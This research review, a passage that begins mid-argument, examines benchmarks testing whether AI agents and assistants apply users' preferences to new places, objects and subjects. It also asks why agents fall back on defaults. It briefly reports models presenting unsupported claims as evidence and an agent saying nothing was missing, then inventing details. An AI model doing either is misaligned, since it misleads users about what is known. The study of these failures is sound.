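Xu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is inferring the preference, not planning with it. This is convincing for storage tasks, where GPT-5.5 made almost no errors once it had the correct preference. But even with it, GPT-5.5 needed nearly ten edits on order tasks, so applying a known preference to a long plan remained difficult. The episodes were also attached to each request, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a real household agent would first have to find them among everything else it had recorded.

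### When the robot has to do the moving

In both of these benchmarks, the language model chooses actions and the simulator carries out the movement. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models that control a simulated robot arm directly from camera images and written instructions. Every instruction included the preference, so the models didn't have to remember it, but they had to learn how to act on it and then do so in a new layout.

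Without training on preferences, the strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a preference about movement, such as keeping away from a certain object, but it did them in its usual way and largely ignored the preference. Its preference score was 24.4%. Each completed task could earn 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference, and the model would get the same score if every completed task earned ¼.

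After training on demonstrations, the model succeeded at 85.0% of tasks across all kinds of preference and scored 82.5% for satisfying them. When the researchers kept the task and preference but changed the layout, its success rate fell to 37.5% and its preference score to 28.4%. Much of the drop in the preference score came from failures at the task itself, since a failed task earns no preference score. Dividing the preference score by the success rate gives a rough measure of how well the model followed preferences in the tasks it completed. This measure fell from 97% in familiar layouts to 76% in new ones.

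On the same measure, the score fell more steeply, from 98% to 61%, for preferences that require the robot to interpret a fact about the user. For example, a robot that knows the user likes to protect table surfaces should put a mug on a coaster. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more layouts helped the model learn preferences, as did adding tasks that involved no preference. New tasks in new layouts remained difficult.

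Unlike *LIBERO-PeRM*, *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests stored records, and it shows how a detailed record can fail when the starting conditions change. This study of warehouse robots gave a navigation agent the record of an expert's route to an item. From the expert's starting point, the agent reached its goal 95.3% of the time with the full record, and every time with a system that retrieved the matching stretch of the route at each step. From a new starting point, both success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points. An agent with no record of earlier trips did 7.1 points better from the new starting point than from the expert's, so the new one wasn't harder in itself.

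A written summary of where things were gave about the same success from either starting point, though from the original one it was less useful than detailed records. When the researchers blocked an aisle, the agent with the summary kept only 39% of its earlier success rate, while the agents with detailed records kept 56% to 58%. These robots were finding items and had no user preferences to follow, so the figures don't predict how a household agent would do. But a household routine stored as a series of steps could fail in a similar way if the agent copies the steps instead of working out what they were for.

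### Different objects, same person

Carrying a preference to new objects is a separate problem from carrying it to a new place. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) studied the first problem in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, using arrangements by 72 people recruited online. Each person organized six sets of objects in one setting, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The systems were given earlier arrangements by that person and had to place the objects missing from another of that person's arrangements.

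The best system used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and put 59% of the objects on the surface the person had chosen. It had no training on these arrangements, but it beat the specialized models that were trained on them, the best of which reached 37%. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute much of the language models' advantage to commonsense. General knowledge can help a model extend a personal habit. If someone keeps bread and peanut butter together, the model can infer that jam might go there too, even if it has never seen that person put jam away.

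When the shelves were mostly empty, the systems were better at grouping the right objects than at choosing the right shelf. A robot can use general knowledge about which things are alike to group objects, but not to work out which of two identical shelves a particular person uses for mugs.

The 59% figure is hard to interpret, because people aren't consistent about where they put things. One participant put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times. When 108 online raters compared the systems' arrangements with the person's earlier ones, between 38% and 61% of them judged the best system's arrangement a perfect match, depending on the type of setting. The raters tolerated most variations in placement. Some objects also appeared in more than one of a person's arrangements, so the score mixes transfer with reuse. Because each person organized only one setting, the study can't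 show whether someone's habits in the fridge carry over to the pantry.

A household robot may have to recognize a user's favorite object in a new place. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, had agents learn personal context about an object in one task and then find that object in another, after moving both the object and the robot's starting position. When a single earlier interaction was enough to identify the object, GPT-5 reached it 8.3% of the time without any history and 24.4% with it. The history helped, but the agent also had to navigate the house by camera, so the low success rate doesn't measure memory alone.

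### What a change of meal would add

When only the location changes, it is fairly clear that the agent should arrange the same objects in the same way on the new surface. A change of meal may also change the objects. The breakfast record doesn't show whether a glass should replace the cup or whether the cereal bowl has any equivalent at dinner, so two sensible agents could set the table differently.

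This makes a meal test harder to score. MEMENTO checks whether particular objects are in particular places, which works if there is one correct arrangement. For dinner, the researchers would have to ask the user what they wanted, or decide which part of the habit is important and accept several arrangements that preserve it.

The commonsense default is also a bigger problem, because an agent that ignores the breakfast record can still set the table well for dinner. The test would therefore need an unusual habit, such as keeping the drink on a separate side table. Researchers could first change only the meal, then change the objects too, to see which change makes the agent fail.

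Some newer benchmarks include parts of such a test. In *MEMORA*, the "Generalize" planning tasks require an agent to combine a stored way of doing something with a person's own objects and places. Its memory stores the method separately from the record of which objects the person has and where they are. An agent planning dinner would need a similar separation to keep the method but replace the cup. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which uses daily records from real people, tests whether a preference in one area of life carries over to another. It includes comparisons that remove one area from the agent's input or keep only that area.

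The same approach could show whether breakfast records affect how an agent lays the table for dinner. The agent would lay it once with those records in memory and once without them. Wang and Srivastava ran a similar check in their study of the resident who falls ill twice. They deleted every sighting from the first illness and reran the second. The simple rule with no language model lost all its improvement, which had therefore come from the stored sightings. The robots that used a language model with the sighting history lost only part of theirs.

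## Do chat assistants extend a known preference to subjects the user never mentioned?

A chat assistant asked about a new subject may have only the reasons behind the user's known preferences to guide it. For example, one user's choice of cosmetics hints at which cleaning products she would want. A household agent that moves a breakfast routine to another table has more to work with, because the routine still involves a cup and a plate.

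In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo and colleagues present RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether models extend a known preference to subjects the user never mentioned. Each of its 100 invented users has ten original preferences that come up in their conversations and three generalized preferences that never do. GPT-4.1 wrote both kinds and derived the generalized ones from the reasons behind the originals.

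The inference usually rests on more than one preference. In the cosmetics example, the user buys only cruelty-free beauty products, prefers home-cooked meals to fast food for her health, and hikes because she values time in nature. Together these suggest she would want natural, eco-friendly cleaning products. Her preference in cosmetics alone would be weaker evidence, since someone can object to animal testing without caring what is in their cleaning products.

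### How the users reveal what they like

The users express their original preferences in four ways, from plain to indirect:

- **Direct statement:** The user states the preference in a single message.
- **Contextualized mention:** The user states it partway through a conversation about something else.
- **Stylistic expression:** The user avoids words such as "like" and "prefer". One user who finds gyms dull says she has never understood how people "drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day".
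- **Experience feedback:** The preference emerges over several conversations. The same user first asks for help with a fitness routine, then reports that a flash mob dance was more fun than any gym session.

The researchers also varied the amount of text given to the model. A user's own conversations come to about 2,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and adding unrelated conversations brought the total to between 37,000 and 247,000. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse with each increase up to 142,000 tokens. At that length, they did even worse when most of the unrelated text came after the user's last relevant remark.

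### Why open-ended questions test more

RealPref has multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended versions of its questions. The multiple-choice версion can sometimes be answered without knowing anything about the user. For the user who dislikes gyms, three of the four suggestions are structured workouts and the fourth is a community dance event, so a model can pick the odd one out. With no conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It got 54.6% of the true-or-false questions right, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

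An open-ended question gives the model no suggestions to compare, so the model has to notice that a preference matters, find it and build an answer around it, as it would in ordinary use. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini led the other models by much more on these questions than on the other two kinds of question.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on three measures. Preference awareness is whether the answer mentions the preference correctly and builds on it, preference alignment is whether the advice suits the user, and answer quality is whether the advice is useful, regardless of the preference.

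Alignment is the most useful of the three here. An answer that follows a preference without mentioning it gets the lowest awareness score, though the user might be happy with it. But an answer can score 4 on alignment just because it happens to leave out something the user dislikes. The judge seems fairly reliable, since its alignment scores correlated at 0.89 with human scores on a sample of 100 answers.

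### What a one-sentence reminder changed

The generalization test used open-ended questions, 37,000 tokens of history, and preferences expressed through experience feedback, the least direct method. All seven models scored lower on generalized preferences than on the original ones. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper has no table showing how much lower the scores were.

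The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to "recall my preference indicated in the conversation history" and answer accordingly. With this reminder, both Qwen models, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek scored higher on generalized preferences than they had on the original preferences without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without the reminder.

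This result doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at generalizing than the other five. Guo and colleagues suspect that the others rarely use preferences in free-form answers unless prompted, which would make their scores without a reminder easy to beat. GPT-5's score without a reminder was higher. A fairer comparison would include the reminder with both kinds of question. The improvement does show that some models can make more of these inferences than they do unprompted. Similarly, GPT-5.5 planned better in the household tests after first stating the preference it had inferred.

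The reminder is also short, at about 35 tokens. In a test of the original preferences with a 142,000-token history, it helped the GPT-5 models about as much as worked examples or retrieved passages did. Retrieval helped more when the history was too long for the model to search well, which was already the case for Qwen3-235B and Gemini at 142,000 tokens and for the GPT-5 models at 247,000. The generalization test included only the reminder, so it doesn't show whether retrieval would find the right passages for a new subject.

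The test also does not show where the models went wrong. A generalized preference may depend on several original ones, each spread over two or three conversations, so a model could fail by missing one of them before it tries to generalize. Asking the same questions after the user states the original preferences directly would help separate failures to understand those preferences from failures to extend them.

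Most of the results come from single runs. Repeated runs of GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30% of the samples gave similar scores, so the main pattern is probably not due to chance in a single run. However, those repeats didn't include the reminder.

### Knowing the reason and using it

PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark, shows more clearly how models use a user's reasons. To build it, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025, *Know Me, Respond to Me*) simulated conversations between chatbots and 20 invented people on 15 topics. GPT-4o wrote the questions about new scenarios. Each starts from the reason a user gave for changing a preference and covers a different activity to which a similar reason might apply. In one example, a user who likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule later mentions having no time to cook, and the correct reply suggests weekly bento-box deliveries.

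Other questions in the benchmark test whether the model remembers why a preference changed. The table compares results on the two kinds of question when the history is about 128,000 tokens long. Each question had four possible replies, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Recalling the reason | Applying a reason to a new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77% | 54% |
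| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 46% |
| o1 | 75% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 29% |
| Average of 15 models | 72% | 36% |

The gap is larger after accounting for guessing. If models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, one that scored 72% would have gotten about 63% of the answers right without guessing, and one that scored 36% only about 15%. These estimates are rough because the wrong replies were plausible, so a model that ignored the user might have picked them more often than chance. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 21% and 20% on new scenarios, which is worse than random guessing.

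These models could therefore often recognize a user's reason but seldom apply one elsewhere. However, the two columns use different questions, so they don't show that a model failed to apply the reason it had remembered.

A longer history doesn't seem to be the main problem. Jiang and colleagues also tested four models with about a million tokens of history. The models' average accuracy across all question types fell from 48% to 37%, but on new scenarios it was 41% with the shorter history and 42% with the longer one.

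The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the history, so the commonsense default should rarely be enough. The official answer may not always be the best one, however. Three people reviewed 90 questions of all types and, by majority vote, judged the official answer better than the alternatives in 90% of cases, but they agreed with each other only moderately. They might disagree because someone can like a fixed time for exercise, as in the yoga example, and still want to choose dinner each evening.

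### Which earlier remarks help

An assistant with a long history has to decide which remarks bear on a new subject. In a test with shorter histories, Jiang and colleagues used text similarity to select five messages for each question and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Answers to questions about new scenarios were among those that improved most. This is surprising because search by text similarity favors surface resemblance, but the messages may have resembled the questions more than one would expect, since GPT-4o wrote each question around a reason similar to the one in the conversation.

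*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similarity search much less useful. It used the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to link preferences on different subjects. For example, a user who avoids small talk and finds parties draining may prefer a Saturday activity with a few close friends. The study tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions, giving them preferences that didn't directly answer the questions.

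| Preferences supplied | New trait-based questions | Questions from PrefEval, an older benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75% | 46.25% |
| Other subjects, mixed traits | 29.25% | 67.50% |
| Other subjects, same trait as the question | 63.00% | 82.50% |

Preferences on other subjects helped little with the new questions unless they reflected the same trait as the correct answer. The researchers had to know that trait to select the matching preferences. Without trait labels, ordinary similarity search gave 30% accuracy, about the same as the mixed preferences. A search model trained to find remarks that reflect the same personality trait raised accuracy to 43%.

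The new questions probably exaggerate how much personality matters, because the researchers had a model write the preferences around the traits. PrefEval did not build its preferences this way, and matching the trait added 15 points over mixed preferences on its questions, compared with about 34 on the new ones. There is some human evidence that traits predict preferences, though it comes from only 15 people. When they saw questions built around their dominant trait, they preferred the predicted answer 91% of the time.

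Inferring tastes from personality can also turn into stereotyping. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), the successor to PersonaMem, gives its invented users some preferences that fit the stereotype of someone like them and some that contradict it. A model is unlikely to guess the contradicting ones.

Shopping data suggest a simpler link between subjects: people look for the same qualities in related products. In *MemoryCD* (2026), giving GPT-5 a user's history with electronics cut its average prediction error for home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30, while the user's history with books helped little. Brand and durability matter for both laptops and blenders, but a person's taste in novels is less useful for predicting what they want in either.

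Training may help models apply a user's preferences to new subjects. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a way to train extra weights that adapt to a user from a few examples. When the subject is new, personalized models' answers win fewer comparisons with other answers. This method cut that drop in win rate by 47.9%, to 5.98 percentage points.

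### Would the user agree?

In RealPref, the correct answer for a generalized preference is one that GPT-4.1 inferred and human reviewers found reasonable, but no user ever confirms it. A preference can follow sensibly from a user's reasons without being one the user holds. The user who prefers cruelty-free cosmetics might buy ordinary bleach because it is cheap, or because someone else in the house does the cleaning.

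Guo and colleagues tried to prevent unwarranted inferences by requiring the old and new subjects to be closely related, such as work emails and project reports. Yet one of their examples infers that a user who likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup prefers independent films to formulaic blockbusters. This is plausible, but many adventurous eaters enjoy blockbusters. The reviewers also checked the inferences by choosing from a list of options, so the odd-one-out problem may have made some inferences seem better supported than they were.

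An assistant that follows the commonsense default in such a case may be reasonably cautious, but RealPref counts this as an error. The assistant could instead offer a few suggestions and ask whether the user would like eco-friendly ones. The scoring rules allow this, since they penalize an answer for asking questions only if it offers no useful suggestions.

*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by having real users decide whether their preferences applied. It uses three months of conversations between an AI assistant and two people who use it for research and analysis, one of whom co-wrote the study. The preferences concern how to do a task, such as what evidence to use or how much detail to give. For example, one user corrected a product analysis for focusing on market share instead of who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product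 without repeating the point. Each user judged whether such a standard should affect the later answer, which produced 66 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how fully each answer met the user's standard, from 0 to 2:

| Model | No history | Full earlier conversation | Model's own summary of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
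| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The scores without history show that the commonsense default already met some of these standards. The earlier conversation helped all three models, but none scored close to 2, even though the researchers had selected the right conversation. The new task was also often similar to the old one, so it required less generalization than going from cosmetics to cleaning products.

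But the share of answers that presented unsupported claims as evidence also rose, from 5.8% without history to 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary. In Yang and Liu's examples, the model supplied the kind of specific evidence the user wanted, but nothing in the task materials supported it. Qwen-Max had the largest increase, while GPT-4o had none. A model judged these failures as well, and the human check was too small to confirm the difference between conditions.

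*JARVIS-Bench* covers more people and newer models. Its 42 participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences and logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days, and the researchers filled out the logs with invented events. Across 54 models, average accuracy rose from 34.8% without any information about the user to 47.2% with the full log. When the models also had a personal profile and a vague summary of the survey answers, the best one, GPT-6 Astra, still reached only 73.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 70.0%. Every family of models did worst on questions that spanned several areas of life.

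In the benchmark's separate test of transfer between areas of life, the researchers removed one area's records, or kept only those, and reported accuracy on questions about that same area. For three sizes of GPT-5, removing leisure records lowered accuracy on leisure questions by 12.8 points on average. Adding only leisure records to an empty history raised it by 20.8 points. The researchers call leisure the dominant source of transfer, but these figures mainly show that leisure records help with leisure questions.

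The figures give weak evidence of transfer. If the full log was at least as useful as the leisure records alone, then a log without leisure records still raised accuracy on leisure questions by at least 8 points over no history (20.8 minus 12.8). Some of that gain could come from events that the researchers kept in every version because they didn't belong to any area. Testing leisure questions with only the food records, then only the work records, would show whether either area helps a model answer them.

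## When an agent ignores a preference, has it forgotten or fallen back on a default?

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, describe an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email. In a later conversation the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. They ask what went wrong. The assistant may have failed to store the allergy, stored it but failed to retrieve it, or had it in context and still answered as it would answer anyone. Better storage or retrieval would fix the first two faults but not the third.

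### Four checks

Researchers can separate these causes with four checks:

- Ask for the preference directly ("Do I have any food allergies?"). A correct answer shows that the system stored the preference and can find it when the question names the subject.
- Make a request that the preference should affect, without mentioning it. This tests whether the preference shapes behavior.
- Make the same request with no memory of the user. This no-memory condition reveals the default.
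- Hand the agent the correct preference, or the passage that contains it, and repeat the request. If this oracle condition fixes the answer, the fault lay in storing, finding or interpreting the preference. If it doesn't, the agent failed to use what it had.

The last check can be done in steps. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a study of deployed agents, first runs the agent normally, then with a perfect search over what the agent itself stored, and finally with the original passages supplied. If the agent's accuracy in the three runs were 50%, 65% and 85%, perfect search would add 15 points and perfect storage another 20. In the remaining 15% of cases, the agent would have had the right passage and still failed.

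### What agents recall and what they act on

Feng and colleagues gave 16 systems a Know test and an Act test for each of 1,000 preferences, which belonged to 50 invented users from PersonaMem-v2. Testing recall and use on the same preference avoids a weakness of PersonaMem, which tested them on different preferences. Four of the systems were language models that read the user's whole history, about 30,000 tokens. The other 12 were memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers.

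In a Know test, the user might ask "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", while in the matching Act test the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The two tests ran in separate sessions, so the Know question couldn't remind the system of the allergy. When given no history, the models passed fewer than 3% of the Know tests.

In the Act test, each model also answered without memory. GPT-5 compared the two answers and passed the one given with memory only if it took the preference into account in a way the other did not. A default answer that happens to suit the user therefore gets no credit. But an agent that remembers the preference can also fail if the default answer was already right and it had no reason to change it.

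The utilization rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the agent also acts on:

utilization rate = (recalled and acted on) ÷ (all recalled)

Suppose an agent recalls 80 of 100 preferences and acts on 48 of those. It also passes the Act test for four preferences it couldn't recall. Its utilization rate is 48 ÷ 80, or 60%. Its overall Act score is 52%, which doesn't separate failures of recall from failures of use and includes four passes that may be luck.

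The researchers also varied how the user revealed each preference. A user with hay fever might say so directly, mention sneezing in an email they want polished, or ask for tablets after describing watery eyes on windy days. The table gives utilization rates, some calculated from the paper's more detailed results.

| System | Stated directly | Mentioned in passing | Implied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
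| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 82% | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 72% | 47% | 52% | 57% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 17% | 16% |

On average, even the best system acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. But Claude did considerably better when the user had stated the preference outright. Much of its shortfall therefore comes from preferences that it could name when asked but that the user had never stated outright.

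GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model that can recall a preference but doesn't act on it. It recalled 99.0% of the directly stated preferences and acted on 38% of those. It had the whole history in its context for both tests, so a failed search can't explain the difference.

These rates may be slightly too high, because an agent can apparently pass some Act tests without remembering the preference. One memory system, Zep, recalled only 2.3% of the preferences that users mentioned in passing but passed 10.8% of the Act tests for them. Something else in the history may have changed its answer, or the judge may have been lenient.

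Agents' difficulty acting on health and emotional preferences seems to depend on the model and may not be inherent in the subject. Feng and colleagues warn that agents are worst at acting on these preferences, where mistakes can do the most harm. Mem0 fits this pattern, with average utilization rates of 45% for health and 38% for emotional matters, compared with 55% to 64% for other types. But Claude had its highest rates, about 71%, on these two types.

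### What went wrong in 722 cases

Mem0 extracts short facts from conversations and searches them when a new request arrives. In 722 cases, it passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Feng and colleagues reran all of these cases under two oracle conditions, one that inserted the original conversation revealing the preference and one that inserted the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They counted a case as a retrieval failure if the answer passed with the conversation, a comprehension failure if it passed only with the plain sentence, and an application failure if it passed with neither.

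| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Mem0 could fail to retrieve a preference it had just recalled, because a request for a picnic resembles a stored fact about hay fever much less than a question about seasonal allergies does.

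"Comprehension" is a debatable name for the largest group, in which GPT-4o-mini had the conversation about sneezing in its context but planned an ordinary picnic. It may have failed to infer that the user has an allergy, or it may have been able to infer this but not considered it while planning. Asking the Know question with the same conversation in context would distinguish these explanations. In MEMENTO, GPT-4o could usually name the relevant preference when asked, so it is at least plausible that GPT-4o-mini could have inferred the allergy but didn't consider it. That would be closer to falling back on a default than to misunderstanding the user.

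The retrieval share is also an inference. The researchers concluded that Mem0 had missed a conversation because supplying it fixed the answer, but the full conversation may have influenced the model more than the short fact Mem0 had extracted from it. Some reruns may have passed for the same unrelated reasons as Zep's answers.

The application failures are easier to interpret because the agent had a plain statement of the preference. There were about 117, or 6% of the roughly 1,800 preferences that Mem0 recalled. Some could have happened because the model was weak or the request left little room to apply the preference. Stating the preference plainly fixed the other 84% of all failures.

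The 722 cases leave out every preference that Mem0 couldn't recall at all, so they understate how often memory is the cause. *EvalMem* (2026) sorted failures by whether the system failed to store, retrieve or use the fact. Across seven memory systems and three datasets, retrieval failures were the most common in every setting. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a tool call from memory, also found that missed retrieval was the largest category. But as the memory systems improved, a growing share of the failures came from evidence that the agent had retrieved but not used. Better retrieval would therefore still leave some failures, and those are more likely to come from a default.

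### Preferences that go against type

If agents fall back on what a certain type of user usually wants, they should do worse with users who differ from that type. Feng and colleagues compared preferences that fit a stereotype of the user with preferences that contradict one. When GPT-4o-mini read the whole history without a memory system, its average utilization rate was 20.1% for stereotypical preferences and 11.0% for contradictory ones. With the memory system Mem0, the pattern reversed, with rates of 55.0% and 63.7%. They conclude that the model alone relies on its general expectations about people, and that retrieved memories override these.

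The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is thin because the whole difference comes from a few cases. The model recalled only about nine of the anti-stereotypical preferences that users had mentioned in passing, and about ten of those they had implied. When users stated preferences directly, it recalled around 200 stereotypical and 200 anti-stereotypical ones, and acted slightly more often on the anti-stereotypical ones (23.0%, against 19.7%).

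Gemini 3.1 Flash is a better test because it recalled far more preferences. When users hadn't stated a preference directly, Gemini acted on about 57% of the stereotypical preferences it recalled and 45% of the anti-stereotypical ones. When users had stated the preference directly, the rates were almost equal, at 79.8% and 77.7%. This pattern is consistent with Gemini relying on general expectations about people when the evidence about the user is weak.

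The financial benchmark *FinPerMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows defaults more directly. It tested seven models on the histories of 276 invented investors. Most questions had six options, and the researchers had labeled each wrong option in advance with the mistake it represented. One mistake was the "zero-memory default", the answer a model might give without knowing the client. Others included reading too much into a single remark and relying on a preference that had since changed.

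The models had the client's whole history in their context, so storage or search failures could not explain their errors. No model answered more than about 39% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and every model's most common type of error was choosing the default. All seven scored 4.5 to 11.2 points lower on investors who departed from their type.

This is stronger evidence than an agent's written thoughts, because the researchers decided what the default answer was before any model chose it. However, a model that misreads a long history might also pick the most generic option, since that option is rarely absurd. Wang and colleagues report only that the three most common errors made up about 66% of all errors, so the share of errors that were defaults is unclear. The investors in the study also changed their preferences according to rules the researchers wrote, and real investors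 may be less predictable.

### How should the agent behave toward this user?

Li and colleagues built MemPABench, the benchmark used in *Why Bother Me Again?*, around 14 attributes of an agent's behavior, such as reply length and whether it asks before sending a message. Each attribute has two or three settings, and a user may want different settings at work and in personal life. Each of the four simulated users therefore has 28 preferences.

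Each user went through 99 sessions with each agent, covering four months of simulated time. In 94 of them, the agent worked on ordinary tasks and could learn from the user's reactions, such as an objection to a message it sent without permission. The other five were scripted events in which a bad outcome led the user to change a preference. The users didn't name the settings they wanted, so the agent had to infer them.

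Afterwards, short tests put the agent in situations where it had to choose a setting. It chose by calling a special tool, so the researchers didn't have to infer its decision from its reply. They tested four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), each with four kinds of memory. Mem0, MemOS and a simple search of raw messages retrieved items by similarity. The fourth, file memory, kept a written summary and put the whole file in the agent's context.

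| Condition | Right setting | Right at work and in personal life | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Preference supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The middle column of results covers only preferences that differ between the two contexts, and the last covers only those that changed.

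Even after 99 sessions, the three retrieval systems did no better than having no memory. To find out why, Li and colleagues sampled the agent's choices and examined what information it had received before each one. An applicable preference was present in only 7 of 334 cases with the retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory. The retrieval searches mostly returned information about which tasks the agent had done in earlier sessions and for whom.

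File memory raised accuracy by 9.6 points over no memory (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), which is less than one would expect given that the file contained the preference in 54% of cases. If agents did as well when the preference was missing from the file as they did with no memory, they chose correctly about 67% of the time when it was present, compared with 99% when the researchers stated it directly. This estimate is rough, because irrelevant notes could have lowered accuracy in the other cases below the no-memory level. It still suggests that a preference somewhere in a long file has much less effect than one stated at the moment of choice.

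### Do the wrong choices point to a default?

Li and colleagues defined a model's default as the setting it chose most often without memory. Some defaults were very firm. GPT-5.6-Sol chose detailed replies in all 24 of its tests without memory, and all four models always chose to acknowledge the user's feelings before starting on the task. Other defaults were weak. GPT-5.6-Sol chose to act without approval in only 18 of 35 tests, so calling this its default overstates how consistent it was.

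In the tests of context and change, most of the wrong choices matched the model's default. The researchers see this as a strong prior that memory has to override. But the match is partly built into the design, because ten of the 14 attributes have only two settings. If a user wants short replies and the default is detailed ones, the only wrong choice is the default. The four attributes with three settings would give a fairer test, since an agent could be wrong without choosing its default.

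When the researchers gave agents the user's preference, the agents still made eight wrong choices in 1,344 tests, and all eight matched the default. If these errors had been random, some would probably have gone the other way, with an agent abandoning its default even though the user wanted it. The default therefore seems to have some influence even when the preference is stated plainly, but it very rarely decides the choice.

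With file memory, agents also sometimes remembered a preference but applied it in the wrong context, an error that a default can't explain. In 26.9% of the pairs where a user wanted different things at work and in personal life, the agent applied one context's preference to both, and that preference wasn't its default. Without memory, this happened in 6.0% of pairs. One user had asked the agent, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The memory file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted all the topics organized in a single reply.

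### Choosing correctly and behaving the old way

An agent that chooses the right setting still has to follow it. A separate model scored the agents' behavior from 1 to 5 without seeing which setting they had chosen. Li and colleagues counted a score of 4 or more as a pass. In the tests where they supplied the preference and the agent chose correctly, five settings lagged behind the rest:

| Chosen setting | Passed | Typical lapse |
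|---|---|---|
| Give the answer without the reasoning | 38% | Added reasons anyway |
| Keep replies short | 50% | Added background and caveats |
| Ask for missing details one at a time | 61% | Filled in details by assumption |
| Ask for all missing details at once | 74% | Asked too little before acting |
| Recommend a single option | 77% | Brought up the alternatives |

Together these five settings passed 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25. Supplying the preference raised the five settings' share of correct choices from 33% to 96%, but raised the share of replies that passed only from 24% to 59%.

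In one such test, a user asked for a calendar entry for dropping off prints at a framing shop but hadn't decided on a day or an arrival time. HY4-Preview chose to ask for missing details one at a time, then wrote that nothing was missing and filled in two of them itself. Other lapses involved writing too much. In a test with file memory, Qwen3.8-27B chose short replies and planned "one compact block" on a purchasing policy, but then wrote six numbered steps with extra advice.

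The scoring is strict in places. HY4-Preview recommended one desk lamp, as the user preferred, but justified this by comparing the lamp with a smaller one. The reply got the lowest possible score because the rules forbid any mention of an alternative, though many shoppers would find the comparison useful. In tests without memory, HY4-Preview chose to recommend a single option 31 out of 33 times, so its usual choice conflicted with its usual way of writing even when no preference was involved.

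### Cause of the failure, or what was left?

When memory returns nothing useful, the agent can only act on its default. The default explains what the agent did, but not why it ignored the preference. Most of the failures with the three retrieval systems in MemPABench were of this kind. The preference almost never reached the agent, and supplying it raised the accuracy of the agent's choice to 99%. A different default would have changed which users got poor service, but the agent still wouldn't have learned anything about them.

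A default is a more likely cause when the agent has a clear statement of the preference and still does the usual thing. The long replies and unwanted explanations in MemPABench fit this description, and some of Mem0's application failures may too.

Many failures fall between forgetting a preference and falling back on a default. GPT-4o-mini planned an ordinary picnic even though its context included a conversation about sneezing. A plain statement of the allergy would usually have changed the plan, but a weaker tendency to plan picnics outdoors would also have prevented the failure. In RealPref, a one-sentence reminder similarly got several models to use preferences they otherwise neglected.

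A cleaner experiment would word all the preferences the same way, with half matching the model's default and half opposing it. If agents failed equally often on both, the default would not be the cause. Researchers would have to score agents on whether their behavior suits the user. The Act test's comparison with a no-memory answer would penalize agents whenever the preference matched the default.

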